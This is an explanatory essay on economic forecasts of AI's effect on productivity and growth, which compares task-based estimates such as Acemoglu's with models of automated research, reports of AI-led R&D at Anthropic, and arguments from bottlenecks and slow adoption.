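Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman began in much the same way, though they didn't use Hulten's theorem. They went through the 39 general work activities in O\*NET and judged, from earlier studies, that generative AI could automate 13 of them, including processing information and scheduling. They counted only work up to the fourth level of difficulty and excluded occupations that are mostly outdoor or physical. By their estimate, 46 percent of the work in office administration was exposed to automation, compared with 44 percent in law and 6 percent in construction.

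They then sorted jobs by exposure. AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which made up 7 percent of employment. It would assist a further 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. The productivity gain has three parts: the labour saved in the replaced jobs, the higher output of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers once they find new, slightly less productive jobs. Most of the gain comes from the second part. With no displacement, the estimate only falls from 1.5 percentage points a year to 1.2.

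For the workers who stay, Goldman relied on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which generally found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. Over ten years that compounds to 22 to 34 percent, and Acemoglu's 27 percent falls in the middle. So Goldman and Acemoglu roughly agree on how much AI helps a worker who uses it, but Goldman applies the gain to most of the workforce, while Acemoglu applies it to 4.6 percent of the economy.

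Goldman's calculation has no equivalent of the 23 percent. Its ten-year period begins only once half of businesses have adopted AI, so slow adoption delays the gain but doesn't reduce it.

OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief follow Acemoglu in combining exposure with measured savings on tasks, but do it industry by industry. They then put the results into a model in which industries buy from one another and compete for customers and workers. Trade between industries spreads the gains, but they shrink as spending and jobs shift towards the industries that AI improves least. The economists take their adoption speeds from earlier technologies, such as the mobile phone. A revised version of their 2024 paper raises the estimated gain to between 0.3 and 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), a Japanese blog post.

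### The most the formula can give

If AI affected every task in the economy, firms adopted it everywhere, and the cost saving were the same as Acemoglu's, the GDP share would be 100 percent instead of 4.6 percent. TFP would rise once by 14.4 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year over ten years.

The table shows results for more extreme inputs. Its last column allows for the extra capital that firms would install. With capital's share of income at 43 percent, Acemoglu's figure, output rises 1.75 times as much as TFP.

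| Assumption | Total rise in TFP | TFP, a year for ten years | Output, a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66 percent | 0.07 points | 0.1 points |
| Aghion and Bunel's inputs | 6.8 percent | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Every task, Acemoglu's saving | 14.4 percent | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Every task, Aghion and Bunel's saving | 22.8 percent | 2.1 points | 3.4 points |
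| Every task, with labour costing nothing | 53.5 percent | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |

In the last row, AI does all human work for free, and the formula still adds less than 7 percentage points a year to growth. With a 2 percent trend, total growth stays below 10 percent, the level where very fast growth begins. The formula's inputs can't go any higher, because a cost can't fall by more than 100 percent and a share of GDP can't exceed the whole.

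Korinek and colleagues, whose scenarios include the path to 15 percent growth, use a similar formula in part of their work. In their most extreme case, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of the instances where they could, and the cost of each falls by more than half. TFP rises 13.4 percent over six years, which the MIT Stone Center converts to 2.1 points a year. This is an average for TFP alone, so it isn't directly comparable with a growth rate that output reaches in 2030.

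### Why the gain comes only once

A cost saving raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Once every firm that wants the bookkeeping software has it, bookkeeping stays 10 percent cheaper but doesn't keep getting cheaper. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution to American productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade as adoption levels off. It projects that GDP will be 1.5 percent higher in 2035 than it would have been without AI, and only 3.7 percent higher in 2075. Aghion and Bunel likewise call their gain transitory.

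Critics object that this treats AI as a single shock, like one product released in 2023 that firms are still installing. Work by Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study the history of automation, suggests that the saving when a firm first replaces a worker with a machine is the wrong thing to measure. If machines improve gradually, the firm makes the switch when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so at first it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. In their historical data, machines got better at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

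Hulten's theorem can accommodate this if one applies it again each year. Suppose machines take over tasks worth 20 percent of GDP and improve at those tasks 5 points a year faster than the people they replaced. TFP growth is then 1 point a year higher for as long as the machines keep improving at that rate and the tasks keep their share of spending. Over ten years, that adds up to about fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate, though it is still not explosive growth. Acemoglu calls this channel the deepening of automation and sets it aside on the grounds that generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier machines took over. That reason applies to tasks that robots and older software already do, but not to those that AI itself will have taken over by 2028.

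### What else the inputs leave out

The exposure data allow for little improvement in AI's abilities. Eloundou and colleagues included new software built on existing language models, so the 20 percent covers more than a chatbot could do at the time, but it doesn't allow for much better models. The savings estimates are even more dated, because Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to fix this by estimating how much more productive professionals become as the models they use improve, and extending the trend. It projects an average productivity boost of 175 percent over the coming decade. Multiplying that by exposure of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 0.57, with no deduction for unprofitable uses, gives a gain of 19.9 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's. Nearly all of the difference comes from expecting models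 to improve and from assuming that firms will use them wherever they can.

The calculation also leaves out new tasks and products. Goldman's economists cite research by David Autor and colleagues, which found that 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. A calculation of how much computers would save on the tasks of 1940 would have included cheaper payroll processing but missed the software industry. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than all the savings he counts. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he thinks AI companies are more interested in automation and advertising than in tools that give workers new tasks. He adds that some new tasks, such as making deepfakes, would raise GDP but leave people worse off.

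He also excludes AI's effect on scientific research, which he thinks is unlikely to produce large advances within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the paper for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excluding the most important ones before the calculation starts.

### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for tiny changes. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) extends it to larger ones. As a task gets cheaper, its share of spending rises or falls, so the next improvement to it adds more or less to output. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. When the elasticity is below one, tasks are hard to substitute for each other, and a task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper. Baqaee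 and Farhi found that in that case the theorem understates the damage from bad shocks and overstates the benefit of good ones.

The formula gives nearly the same result with the productivity boost as with the cost saving when the improvement is small, but not when it is large. With a 175 percent boost, people produce 2.75 times as much per hour, so each unit takes 64 percent less labour. Using the boost in the formula gives 19.9 percent, while using the saving gives 7.2 percent. Changes this large require a full calculation, which gives about 10 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses.

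The restriction to small changes doesn't by itself make official forecasts too low, because the usual correction for it lowers the estimate while people still do many of the tasks. The exception is an economy in which machines can do nearly everything, which is a possible case in Acemoglu's own model. Machines in the model are made from the economy's output. If they could do enough tasks cheaply enough, each unit of output spent on machines would return more than one unit, the economy could grow without more workers, and "overall output can reach infinity". Acemoglu rules this out by assumption. That is sensible for a paper about automating 4.6 percent of the economy, but the formula therefore describes only small changes from today's economy and can't show whether such growth is getting closer.

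### The case for measured savings

Acemoglu replies to more optimistic forecasters that a simple framework with measured inputs puts some limits on what they can assume. Without measurements, a forecaster can assume any saving, however large, for an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Savings measured in experiments have actually occurred, and they probably overstate what AI would save elsewhere, because researchers tested it where it was likely to work. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit, and Acemoglu cites research suggesting that this took 20 years or more with digital technology.

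Some later evidence supports him. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study of Danish administrative records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that adopting chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours. Earnings and hours don't measure productivity directly, since people can get more done in the same hours for the same pay, but gains as large as those in the experiments might be expected to affect at least one of them. The World Bank adds that expert users sometimes gain nothing or lose time, and that the measured gains come from early adopters, who may not be typical.

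Acemoglu called 0.66 percent an upper bound partly because fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019. That reason is now weaker, because the share of firms using AI had reached just under a fifth by 2026, according to the World Bank.

Measured savings are the right basis for estimating what the AI of 2023 was worth. Using them for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI in 2033 will save about as much per task, on about the same tasks, and no experiment supports that. The assumption would be a reasonable default for a product that changes slowly, but for AI it is itself a bold forecast. Acemoglu is more careful about this than many who quote his number. He writes that AI revolutionising the whole economy "cannot be completely ruled out", and that his paper does not address it.

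## Automated research, the channel most estimates leave out

The task-based formula treats a research laboratory like any other workplace. Americans spend about 3.5 percent of GDP on research and development, so if AI halved the cost of this research, the formula would give a one-time productivity gain of 1.75 percent. But research is meant to raise productivity in the rest of the economy, and its results last long after the spending ends. To estimate the value of faster research, forecasters need an equation for how research becomes technology, and most official estimates don't contain one.

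### An equation for new ideas

Economists call such an equation an idea production function. The usual version comes from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new technology per year = constant × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but it is probably lower, because some of them would be working toward the same discovery. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects further research. Tools such as microscopes and computers raise φ, while the tendency to make the easy discoveries first lowers it, possibly below zero.

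Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder, so research effort has to keep rising just to hold growth steady. Growth settles at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the number of researchers rises by 2 percent a year and φ is 0.5. Technology then grows by a steady 2.8 percent a year if λ is 0.7, or 1.2 percent if λ is 0.3. Jones wanted to explain why rich countries had hired far more scientists since the 1950s without growing any faster. In this model, they needed more scientists to keep growing at the same rate.

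Now let AI do the research. On a fixed number of chips, better AI means more artificial researchers, or faster ones. In the simplest case R rises in proportion to A, so A can take its place:

new technology per year = constant × A^(φ+λ)

Growth accelerates if φ + λ is above 1 and slows if it is below. In the first example the sum is 1.2, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. In the second the sum is 0.8, so each doubling divides the growth rate by the same factor, and the next takes about 15 percent more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

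| φ + λ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make technology about a thousand times better. In the top row, the doublings become so short that A reaches infinity after 7.7 years. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then, but it could fail after three doublings or after thirty.

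In the bottom row, progress slows from the start, but technology still improves a thousandfold in 20 years. At 2.8 percent a year, that would take about 250 years. A sum below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a burst of very fast progress when AI first takes over research.

The equation also weakens the usual argument from history. While people do the research, an economy with a sum of 1.2 and one with a sum of 0.8 both grow steadily, so we can't tell from a century and a half of steady growth which one we have. They diverge only once research effort starts to depend on technology. Something similar happened in the more distant past, when better farming fed more people and more people had more ideas. That loop weakened when richer parents began having fewer children. In Davidson's argument for explosive growth, as *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*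 (2023) recounts it, AI systems take the place of the extra people.

### The argument since 2017

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models research as a set of tasks, with machines taking over a growing share. If machines eventually do all of them, growth can accelerate without limit. But if people keep even one essential task, and the other tasks are poor substitutes for it, that task limits how fast the economy can grow. The paper also shows that gradual automation can keep growth steady by making up for a shortage of new researchers. This may describe the recent past, since computers have been taking over parts of research for decades.

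They also worried that good ideas might run out. They wrote that better AI would help the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

Economists disagree about how much explosive growth depends on automated research. *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025), an article in *The Economist*, argues that explosive growth requires AI to improve technology, since an economy with automated factories and fixed technology would settle at a constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The two positions are compatible, because factories that build more factories could grow much faster than today's economy, but with fixed technology their growth rate wouldn't keep rising.

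In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, research in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even if returns in one field are poor. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other fields was enough to set off runaway growth within six years.

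*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies feed back into their own production to some extent, and that AI has done so for a long time. The paper reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger case in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. That is the right test, because an AI company that improves its models faster after doubling its staff and chips hasn't shown that it could do so without the extra inputs.

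### How large the returns are

The condition that φ + λ is above 1 is equivalent to the ratio λ/(1−φ), usually written r, being above 1. When people do the research, r links technology growth to growth in research effort, so researchers can estimate it by dividing a technology's observed rate of improvement by the observed growth rate of research effort on it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, or about 7 percent a year over four decades. Even so, chip density grew by about 35 percent a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply an r of only about 0.3.

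Ideas got harder to find in both cases, as they do whenever φ is below 1. The condition for acceleration already allows for this, so an objector has to show that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to prevent acceleration. They clearly do on the economy-wide estimate, at least if better technology is the only thing raising research effort, but they clearly don't on the estimate for chips.

Software for AI falls somewhere in between. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They also had to guess how much faster research would go once AI could do all of it, and how far software is from its physical limits. They estimated a 60 percent chance that an explosion would pack more than three years of AI progress into one.

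In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, estimates the odds that each of three loops would sustain accelerating progress. It gives the software loop by itself a chance of about 50 percent, a loop in which AI also improves chip designs about 65 percent, and one in which AI and robots produce more chips about 80 percent. The loops with better odds are slower, since a chip factory takes years to build.

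These probabilities are researchers' judgements, and Davidson contributed to much of the work. The historical ratio for software is also hard to interpret, because AI companies bought enormous numbers of chips in the same years that they hired researchers. Some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from bigger experiments, in which case the true returns to research labour are lower than they look.

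Another difficulty is treating research effort, R, as a quantity that can be added up. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible, which seems right. Its model separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Running a mediocre AI researcher on a tenth of the computing power improves only efficiency. A forecast of acceleration needs some reason to expect both kinds of progress.

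### Experiments and validation

The equation has a single term for research effort, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments on and data to train on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies both as possible limits on software progress. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. Even if AI does the first half instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast. If experiments take up just a tenth of the time, the project can finish up to ten times as fast.

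These shares aren't fixed. A better researcher might choose more informative experiments, or get the same information from smaller ones. In some cases, people have also been the scarce input. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, found that human review of AI-written code had become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. More AI can relieve that bottleneck if companies come to trust it with the reviewing, but it can't easily provide a larger data centre. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth, provided that automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

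Outside software, testing an idea can take much longer than coming up with it. A company that wants to know whether a drug extends life by five years has to wait about five years, or find an earlier sign that doctors and regulators will accept. This is a much better reason to expect slow growth in medicine than in AI itself, where researchers can often test an idea within days.

### AI research inside the companies

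Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defined recursive self-improvement as AI autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and added, "We are not there yet." Three months later, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how far along it was. One of the paper's three measures is the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. Claude led 26 percent of that work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

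"Led" here means that AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it, as KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports from Reuters. About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

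The method has an obvious weakness, because Claude does the grading. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Even if the grades are right, the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. AI could lead a quarter of the work while researchers spent the time they saved waiting for chips.

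Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic tested Claude on this by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments taken from real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to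 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. They also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year. Both findings count against the view that scarce chips already prevent AI from speeding up research.

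But the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The company's own view was slightly more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

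According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate is lower when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate its speed-up since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's staff also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

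AI has probably begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, though by how much is still uncertain. It is still unknown whether φ + λ is above 1. When AI first takes over part of the research, effective effort rises and research speeds up, whatever this sum is. If the company then stopped adding chips and staff, the pace would later fall back with a sum of 0.8 but keep rising with a sum of 1.2. No company has stopped adding them, so this is untested.

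Faster AI research is different from faster economic growth. A stands for the quality of AI models when the subject is Anthropic's laboratory, but for productivity in places like hospitals, farms and building firms in an economic forecast. Better models could raise that productivity by doing people's jobs or by speeding up research in other fields. The task-based estimates include some of the gain from AI doing people's jobs and almost none of the gain from faster research.

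### How official estimates handle research

Goldman's 2023 study and the OECD's papers add up savings on existing work and don't count any extra technology that cheaper research would produce. Georgieva's half point also comes from saving labour. The BIS median summarises other people's studies, so it omits whatever they omit. Several of these estimates share Acemoglu's framework, and he at least excludes the channel openly, because he thinks it is unlikely to matter much within ten years.

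In their analysis for the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), Kose and Stamm note that the most transformative projections emphasise faster scientific discovery. But in their own scenarios they choose a rate of TFP growth and feed it into a standard production function, so AI progress cannot change how fast technology grows in the model. They list AI-driven innovation among the subjects that need more research. That is a fair description of the literature in June 2026, but their range leaves out the mechanism that the highest forecasts depend on.

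IMF economists went further in April 2026. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) cite the model by Davidson and colleagues and write that automating AI research "may generate powerful feedback mechanisms". They add that intelligence explosions are "not inevitable", because of diminishing returns and the need to validate results, and that the outcome could be bounded or explosive depending on the strength of the feedback. This summarizes the theory well. The paper came out of a workshop that the IMF held with Anton Korinek's research group at the University of Virginia, and the views are the economists' own.

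But their scenarios don't use it. Both cover five years and assume that AI improves rapidly, but they differ in how quickly businesses and workers adopt it. Both therefore assume the same rate of improvement, whereas in the theory that rate depends on how much research AI is doing.

Economists at these institutions probably know about the research on explosive growth. *AI could trigger explosive growth*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking, covered Trammell and Korinek's argument that earlier research may have underestimated AI. Hong Kong's monetary research institute hosts slides for an early version of the model in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). But economists have no agreed value of r to put in a forecast. Plausible values for software range from well below 1 to well above it, and a small increase around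 1 turns a fading boost into an accelerating one. A forecaster who has to defend a single number will be tempted to leave the equation out.

Leaving out automated research amounts to assuming that AI adds nothing through research, which is too low even on pessimistic assumptions. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of 0.3 for the whole American economy, which is far too weak for technology to keep accelerating by itself. With that r and no feedback, if AI halved the cost of research once, so that the same money bought twice as much, technology would eventually be about 23 percent better than otherwise. If TFP had been growing by 1 percent a year, and twice as much research at first doubled that rate, TFP would be about 8 percent higher after ten years than without AI. The task-based formula gave 1.75 percent for the same event.

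## Bottlenecks and slow adoption, the reasons given for modest growth

Official economists have a better defence of modest forecasts than the task-based formula. They argue that even very capable AI would leave parts of the economy hard to improve, and that businesses would take decades to use it well. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is about this argument. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

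### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes to perform Beethoven as it did two hundred years ago. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that musicians' pay had still risen, because they could otherwise take jobs in industries where output per worker had grown. Concerts, nursing and teaching therefore became more expensive compared with factory goods. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on services that don't, and the growth of the whole economy slows toward that of its slowest parts, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Jones argues in a set of lecture slides (2025) that growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The World Bank cites the cost disease as a reason the economy might gain little even if AI does well on particular tasks.

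The weak-link argument applies the same idea to production. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells its standard example, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and their failure destroyed it even though the other parts worked. Jones makes the same point about computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

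### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Economists usually express this with a constant-elasticity production function:

output = [sum of share × (output of each task)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose the economy consists of two equal halves and σ is 0.5. The equation then simplifies to

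1 ÷ output = ½ ÷ (output of the first half) + ½ ÷ (output of the second half)

Both halves start at 1, so total output is 1. If AI makes the first half ten times as productive, total output rises to 1.82. If AI makes it infinitely productive, total output rises only to 2, because the second half hasn't changed.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general rule. If tasks with a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and everything else stays put, output is multiplied by

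(1 ÷ (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to output if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers are paid for, or a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 19 percent.

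A gain of 19 percent over ten years is about 1.75 percentage points a year, more than three times Georgieva's half point. Weak links alone therefore can't justify the official forecasts. A forecaster also has to assume that AI will do much less than all cognitive work, or that firms will take several decades to adopt it.

### How low the elasticity is

The 19 percent figure depends heavily on σ. Automating all cognitive work raises GDP by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

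Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti rely instead on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. These average 0.3 in one survey of the literature and fall between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent papers. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits, because the estimates partly reflect firms moving tasks from workers to machines, and so overstate how easily one task can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu's work on explosive growth uses a different survey, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

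Jones and Tonetti also offer evidence from computers. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power had multiplied. If σ were above one, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computers as they got cheaper.

The same numbers also show what the formula leaves out. If σ were 0.5 and computers had kept the same uses, every hundredfold fall in the price of computing would have cut its share of income by a factor of about ten. Computing has become at least a hundred times cheaper since 2000, yet its share has fallen by less than a third. Businesses kept finding new tasks for computers, which is how most growth from automation has happened. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they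 would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed, even with the machines they already used improving as fast as they did. (They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and the figure drops to 57 percent if σ is 0.1.)

Another, more general objection is that these estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and equipment prices, and AI that could do a third of the economy's work for almost nothing would be a far larger change. People might find new substitutes for the remaining human work, because nobody looks for them at today's prices, or they might find that some of that work has no substitute. The objection applies even without full automation, and it makes both high and low forecasts less certain.

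### When freed workers move

The formula also keeps every worker in the same job. If AI does half the work in the economy, the people who used to do it are free to do something else. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of nine objections to such growth, work out what happens if they move. In the example with two halves, the second half gets twice as many workers and produces twice as much, so total output is four times what it was instead of twice. The multiplier becomes

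(1 ÷ (1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

The table compares the two rules. Its columns for movement let equipment move along with workers.

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, workers and equipment move | σ = 0.5, nothing moves | σ = 0.5, workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.78 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2.69 | 2 | 4 |
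| 90 percent | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| All | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If workers move but equipment stays where it is, the gain from automating all cognitive work is about 48 percent instead of 19 percent.

A fourfold rise over ten years is growth of 15 percent a year, which is very fast, and people would still be doing half of today's tasks. So this reply to the weak-link argument doesn't depend on full automation, but it assumes that within the decade accountants can become as good at nursing or wiring houses as the people who already do those jobs. It also assumes that AI is close to infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this last assumption exaggerates the gain, and estimate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

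Moving workers to other jobs raises output once, but it doesn't overcome Baumol's cost disease either, because it leaves more of the workforce in jobs where productivity improves slowly. Growth falls back afterward unless AI also raises productivity in those jobs.

### Energy, data centres and physical work

Barhoumi and colleagues at the IMF list more concrete obstacles: electricity, grid capacity, data centres and work that has to be done in person. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI companies have increased investment far more than the chip makers that supply them have. American export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over two years, while other export prices fell or hardly changed. Rising prices are a sign of shortage, though they also give suppliers a reason to build more factories.

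In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu object that economists usually treat AI as one more kind of capital, while computer scientists apply the growth rates of computing to the whole economy. Their model instead divides the economy into two sectors. They explain in Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that the intelligence sector covers whatever people can do remotely by processing information. The physical sector covers the rest, and it can't expand at anything like the speed of computing.

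If physical inputs stay constant, each further increase in intelligence adds less, an effect Kording calls intelligence saturation. He gave Penn Today the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person might find a quicker way, but moving the books by hand still takes a minimum amount of time.

The obvious reply to the argument that physical work limits growth is that robots could do that work. If they could do most of it, including building more robots, the physical sector could grow too, and the model would no longer treat it as fixed. Removing the limit entirely would require robots to do nearly all physical work. Robots that did only half would still ease the limit a good deal, as would former office workers who took physical jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot, but they don't know what a robot with human dexterity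 would cost, and they list this among the questions that could change their minds.

They also argue that the economy is far from the limits of natural resources. Sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They think output could grow about a hundredfold even if energy and land use had to rise in proportion. At 30 percent a year, that would take between 17 and 18 years.

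This answers the claim that growth must stop soon, but official economists worry mostly about how quickly anyone can build power lines and data centres. On that question, Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which grew by around 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent in its best years. Because this was catch-up growth, it is weak evidence of how fast a rich country can invent, but better evidence of how fast a country can build. Doubling that pace with AI's help seems possible, but no large economy has done it.

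### Adoption lags and the productivity J-curve

Before electricity, a factory usually had one steam engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the work, which could mean putting up a new building. The World Bank says electrification took decades because of this reorganization and because the surrounding infrastructure had to be built. The economic historian Paul David called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", in a passage that Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to the US Senate. Computers spread faster, but they too changed productivity only after businesses had changed how they worked.

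Aldasoro and colleagues describe many firms as being in a "wait-and-see" phase, unsure about regulation, costs, reliability and how to reorganise. Barhoumi and colleagues see legal uncertainty, habit and lack of trust as bigger obstacles than the price of access, and report that the cost of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent. But Aldasoro and colleagues also found that nearly 80 percent of firms indicated in recent earnings calls that they planned to automate more of their work. Managers on those calls are talking to investors, who like to hear about AI, so the figure is better evidence of what firms intend than of what they will do.

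Reorganising also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm makes 100 units a week with 100 employees, and assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90, and statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they don't count the new procedures as something the firm produced. The next year the ten return to their usual jobs, everybody is 20 percent more productive, and output rises to 120, so recorded productivity rises by a third. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later climb the productivity J-curve in 2021.

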